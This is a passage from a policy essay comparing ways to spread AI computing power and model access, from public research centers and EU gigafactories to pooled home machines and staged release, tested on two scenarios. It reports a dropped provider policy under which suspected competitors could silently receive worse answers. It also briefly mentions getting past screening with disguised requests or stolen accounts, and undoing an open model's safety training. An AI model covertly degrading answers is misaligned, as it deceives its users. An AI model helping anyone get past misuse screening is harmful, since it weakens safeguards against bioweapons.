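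The main American program, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), lends computing power to researchers and students. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* reports that the program has supported more than 600 research teams since 2024. Its 28 private contributors include companies whose power a public program might be expected to offset. Amazon offers its cloud and Anthropic its models, according to GovTech. Granted AI's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* puts the program's capacity at around 3.77 exaflops (billions of billions of calculations a second) but doesn't specify how many bits each calculation uses. If these are 16-bit calculations, NAIRR has the equivalent of about 3,800 H100s. If they are the 64-bit calculations common in scientific computing, it has the equivalent of many more.

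The European Union has bigger plans. It has 19 AI Factories, which CEPS's *EU Plans for AI (Giga)factories* (2025) describes as sites with up to 25,000 advanced chips each. In July 2026 it invited bids for up to seven gigafactories, with up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion from private investors, according to ERA Portal Austria (2026). Companies will lead the projects, and the EU and participating countries will buy computing time from them, so the public will be a large customer rather than the owner.

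Techzine's *EU's €20B AI gigafactory plan faces growing backlash* reports that each site is planned to have at least 100,000 chips. If each chip were as powerful as those in Colossus 2, seven sites with 100,000 chips each would have about 1.75 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 alone to have 1.8 million early in 2027. The European sites probably won't open before 2028, because bidding runs until February 2027 and eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories* gives them 18 months after contracts are signed. The size of the largest data center has been doubling every seven months, according to Epoch, so by then the biggest commercial ones may be several times larger than Colossus 2 is now. The European sites will probably also depend on American chips, since the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm.

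Critics quoted by Techzine doubt that the gigafactories will be enough, or that Europe should build general-purpose sites rather than sites for particular fields. The sites could still matter a great deal for resilience, because a country with enough chips of its own and a good open model can keep its hospitals running during a cut-off, even without the world's largest data center.

### Pooled home machines

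Folding@home, which simulates proteins on volunteers' home computers, passed one exaflop of combined computing power in spring 2020. This worked because each computer could finish its piece without communicating with the others. A large language model is harder to divide among computers because every token has to pass through all of its layers in order.

Suppose 44 people each hold part of Kimi K3 on a gaming card with 32 gigabytes of memory. If passing data from one home to the next takes 30 milliseconds, each token takes at least 1.3 seconds, and a 1,000-token answer takes at least 22 minutes. Many users could share the chain at once, which would raise its total output but not speed up any one answer. Petals, a research project from 2022, ran a model with 176 billion weights this way at about one token a second. Pooling also gives up some privacy, because a stranger's machine handles data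 that may be enough to reconstruct the request.

*Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* proposes a way to avoid the delay. Its models refine a whole passage at once, so the data crosses the network once per answer instead of once per token. Spheroid Labs, the company behind it, ran a speed test at the scale of a 75.8-billion-weight model on three machines connected over the public internet. But the machines had data-center chips, and the test did not measure the quality of a trained model that large.

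BlockTrain's training experiments used much smaller models. In one simulation, quality was the same whether 86% or all of the workers' updates arrived in time, but clearly worse when only 22% did. Home users turn their computers off, play games on them and have slow upload speeds, so keeping enough of them participating may be the hardest part. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model from 2024, showed that training across continents can work, but its contributors supplied up to 112 H100s in data centers.

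| | Approximate H100-equivalents | Compared with Colossus 2 in August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 | 100% |
| Seven EU gigafactories, planned | 1,750,000 or more | 157% |
| Ten million laptops like the journalist's | 25,000 | 2% |
| Alps, Switzerland | 10,800 | 1% |
| NAIRR, if measured at 16 bits | 3,800 | 0.3% |
| INTELLECT-1 at its peak | 112 | 0.01% |
| Public AI's Zurich machines at launch | 8 | 0.0007% |

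The laptop figure includes only raw computing power. The laptops could run many small, separate jobs, but they couldn't work together as the machines in a data center do.

### The five arrangements compared

| | A few closed providers | Competing hosts | Public centers | Personal machines | Staged release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Market concentration | High | Low among hosts, high in chips | Lower if the centers are large enough | Low for easy work | High at the frontier, lower below it |
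| Gatekeeping power | Strong | Weak for any one host | Passes to officials or a board | Almost none over existing copies | Strong over dangerous capabilities |
| Risk of political concentration | Highest | Somewhat lower | Depends on independence from the government | Somewhat lower | Depends on who does the vetting |
| After a cut-off | Work stops | Users move | Work continues if the center controls its chips | Work continues | Ordinary work continues |
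| Control of misuse | Best for ordinary users | Weak | Good on its own machines | Weakest | Good while every capable developer takes part |
| Cost per unit of work | Low, but prices may be high | Low | Low if the machines stay busy | High for heavy use | Low for open models |
| Who could reverse it | The providers or their government | Developers, by ending releases, or governments | Whoever controls the budget | Nobody for old models, developers for new ones | Developers or the vetting body |

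Some of these judgments are debatable. Competing hosts reduce market concentration more than political concentration because most of them need chips that a few companies own or sell. Twenty hosts that rent machines from the same cloud company give customers twenty firms to choose from, but a government could stop them all by ordering that company to switch off those machines.

Personal machines also reduce political concentration only slightly, because they barely change how much capacity a would-be ruler has. They would help more than this if secrecy and communication decide struggles for political power, and less if large numbers of AI workers do.

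Public centers are the hardest to judge because so much depends on who runs them. A center that serves everyone under published rules could be a better gatekeeper than a company, but a ministry could also use it for patronage. A center that leaves its hardware idle half the time pays about twice as much per token as one that uses it fully. Funding is also uncertain. NAIRR's pilot was set to expire in January 2026 and is now becoming permanent (GovExec, 2026), but the award for its new operations center provides $35 million over only five years (Bruch, 2026), so the program will still depend on renewed funding.

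Some critics think staged release would entrench the largest companies. Scott (2026), in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, argues that the industry's letters on open weights and on slowing frontier development point toward a "two-tier arrangement." Under it, customizable models would spread through the economy while a small circle of frontier companies helped define the dangers and write the rules. This could happen if the developers do the vetting, but it is a less persuasive objection to having any restrictions, because someone independent of the companies could decide who gets access.

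### Proposals for sharing capabilities and capacity

Forethought proposes different rules for different capabilities:

- Several government bodies should oversee military capabilities, which should not be widely available.
- People who secure critical systems should get hacking capabilities before everyone else, with several parties watching that they fix the flaws they find instead of exploiting them.
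- A lab's employees and outside auditors should have its AI research capabilities, so that nobody can build secret loyalties that others are unable to detect.
- Most strategic capabilities should be widely available. If some are too disruptive to publish, developers should still share them with auditors, foreign governments and representatives of all political parties.

But one general model may have all of these abilities. A closed provider can give each customer different permissions, while the developer of an open model would have to remove the dangerous skills before publishing the weights, which is much harder for hacking than for biology.

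Forethought also advises against a single national AI project unless it is needed to reduce other risks, though it accepts that one might slow a dangerous race and guard model weights better. If a country builds one anyway, several private organizations should have licenses to adapt its models and sell access to them. Licenses would give customers a choice of seller, but they would protect the opposition only if the government couldn't cancel them all at once.

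Konwinski wants governments, philanthropists and companies to fund a research commons with frontier-scale computing. He objects to a "permissioned frontier" in which a few labs decide who may do advanced research. His example is an Anthropic policy under which users who appeared to be training competing models could have received worse answers without being told. Anthropic dropped the policy after criticism. Konwinski concedes that even a rich commons would have less money than the biggest labs, but he hopes this will lead researchers to methods the labs overlook.

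A commons would be most valuable for inspection, since outside researchers could study large models without a developer's permission. It would do less for ordinary users, who need a reliable service. Its independence would also depend on its donors. Schneier, in *Rewiring Democracy Now*, notes that the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that publishes its data and code along with its models, relies on Google and Nvidia for computing. NAIRR suggests that a commons could attract plenty of researchers, but NAIRR is hundreds of times smaller than the commons Konwinski has in mind, at least by the 16-bit estimate.

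Antitrust authorities could try to keep different parts of the industry in different hands. Forethought favors separate organizations for adapting models and selling access, and would discourage AI companies from designing their own chips. Separating the organizations would help competing hosts, but discouraging in-house chips could backfire by leaving Nvidia with more power, because Google's chips are among the few serious alternatives to Nvidia's.

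Portability rules would make it easier to leave a host. The EU's Data Act already requires cloud companies to help customers switch, and is due to ban switching fees from January 2027. A useful rule for AI customers would also cover any model versions they had adapted and the assistant's stored memories of its user. Such a rule costs little and is hard to object to, but it works only if another host offers a suitable model.

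A more radical idea, which Sam Altman suggested in 2024, is to give everyone a share of a future model's computing time instead of a basic income. People could use, sell or give away their share. If governments set aside a tenth of the output of the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, each person on earth would get at most about 700,000 tokens a month, enough for 28 translations as long as the journalist's.

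If people can sell their shares, though, ownership may soon become concentrated again. Russia gave its citizens tradable privatization vouchers in 1992, and many sold them cheaply to buyers who ended up controlling large companies. A ban on sales would prevent this, while still letting people lend their shares to a union, a charity or a political party. The deeper problem is that a share is only a claim on somebody else's data center, so it depends on the owner honoring it and on a court enforcing it if the owner refuses.

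A capacity limit would directly restrict how much computing power one company could hold. From the 1990s until 2003, American regulators similarly capped how much radio spectrum a mobile carrier could hold in one area. If each company were limited to 20% of the world's AI computing power, Google, which has around 25%, would have to sell some of its chips. The limit would hardly raise the cost of inference, because most of the saving from batching comes from filling a single rack. But it could hinder the largest training runs, and companies might evade it through leases and subsidiaries.

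A corporate cap also wouldn't limit a government that could commandeer every company's chips. Forethought's narrower proposal addresses that danger better. It would bar any one person from directing enough military AI systems to stage a coup, and would have the military buy from several providers. Someone would still have to work out how many systems are enough for a coup, which is difficult because coups have succeeded with a few battalions.

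### A government cuts off its opposition

Suppose two weeks before an election, a government orders AI providers to refuse service to the main opposition party. The party's 200 employees use AI to translate leaflets, check result sheets from 20,000 polling stations and answer voters' questions.

If a few closed providers supply most AI inference, a government might be able to cut off a political party before an election by sending orders to just three companies. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply with the Fable 5 order, and providers can usually tell which accounts belong to an organization. The providers could sue, but a court might not rule before the election. They might also have to hand over the party's past requests. The danger is greatest in the providers' home country, because a foreign provider could refuse and accept losing the market.

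With competing hosts, the party needs only one to refuse the order. If each of 20 hosts had an independent 10% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refused would be 88%, compared with 27% for three closed providers. But hosts in the same country answer to the same courts and police, so all 20 might comply. Five hosts in five countries could protect the party better than 50 in one, if the party could still pay them and reach them over the internet. An American party would have the most trouble, because most of the world's AI chips are in the United States.

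A public center under a minister's control might be the worst supplier, because the minister could cut the party off without writing to anyone. An independent center with a legal duty to treat parties equally would be much safer. Britain's main broadcasters have a comparable duty to carry election broadcasts from the larger parties. A cooperative with machines in several countries, as Public AI has, could also move the party's requests abroad.

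The party's own laptops would keep working. Running around the clock, 200 of them could generate about 340 million tokens a day, 1% of what a full rack produces. That is plenty for translating leaflets and checking the result sheets, but not for giving a million voters a 1,000-token answer each day, which takes a billion tokens. The police could seize the laptops, but raiding a party's offices is slower than sending a letter, and voters would notice.

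Under staged release, the party could keep using open models but might lose access to the newest restricted ones. That loss would matter most for security, because the party's email may be easy to break into if government agencies have the best hacking model and the party doesn't. To protect the party, Forethought's proposal to share strategic capabilities with all parties would have to include defensive hacking tools, and the law would have to stop the government from removing a party from the list of recipients.

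### A small group seeks help with a pathogen

Suppose five people with some laboratory training want a model's help in making a dangerous virus. They have money for computers, and nothing in their records would alarm a provider.

Closed providers can screen the group's questions, shut down its accounts and call the police. The group might evade the screening by disguising its purpose or using stolen accounts, but every question would carry some risk of exposure.

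Competing hosts are a weaker barrier for the same reason that they protect the opposition, because the party needs only one host that disobeys the government and the group needs only one that is careless. If each of 20 hosts independently had a 90% chance of screening biological requests properly, the chance that at least one failed to would be 88%. A law requiring every host to screen for a short list of biological requests would help with hosted models, but the group could still rent bare machines and install the weights itself.

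A public center that lends computing time to named research teams, as NAIRR does, knows much more about its users than a free chat service does. Neither can control a copy of a model that someone has downloaded. Hernández-Cano and colleagues acknowledge that anyone can undo the safety training of an open model such as Apertus. They therefore filtered toxic and personal material from its training data and left it to whoever runs the model as a service to block jailbreaks.

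If the group runs the model on a personal machine, nobody can refuse its requests. The main obstacles are then the limits of the information the model can provide and the difficulty of the laboratory work. The trial in which AI made little difference to beginners is little reassurance here, because these five people have some training and could use a newer model.

Staged release could be the strongest barrier. Developers would remove dangerous biological capabilities from the models they publish, and the group would have to pass for a legitimate laboratory to get access to them. But the best open models trail the frontier by only about three months, which is far too little time to produce a vaccine. Developers would therefore have to withhold these capabilities until good defenses existed, and every capable developer would have to take part, including those in China.

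| Rank, with 1 as the best | Keeps the opposition working | Keeps help from the pathogen group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A few closed providers | 5 | 2 |
| Competing hosts | 2 | 4 |
| Public centers | 4 | 3 |
| Personal machines | 1 | 5 |
| Staged release | 3 | 1 |

The two rankings place closed providers, competing hosts and personal machines in nearly opposite order. Public centers would move to second place in the first scenario if they were independent and spread over several countries. Staged release would fall to fourth in the second scenario if even one developer published an equally capable model with its biology knowledge intact.

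Staged release does fairly well in both scenarios because the two groups want different things. A political party loses nothing if it can't get help with biological viruses, so a short list of forbidden biology topics gives a government little power over its opponents. Hacking is a harder case because the party needs the same skills to protect its servers that a criminal needs to break into them. Whoever decides which defenders get those skills early has power over the party, and a government facing an election should not make that decision alone.
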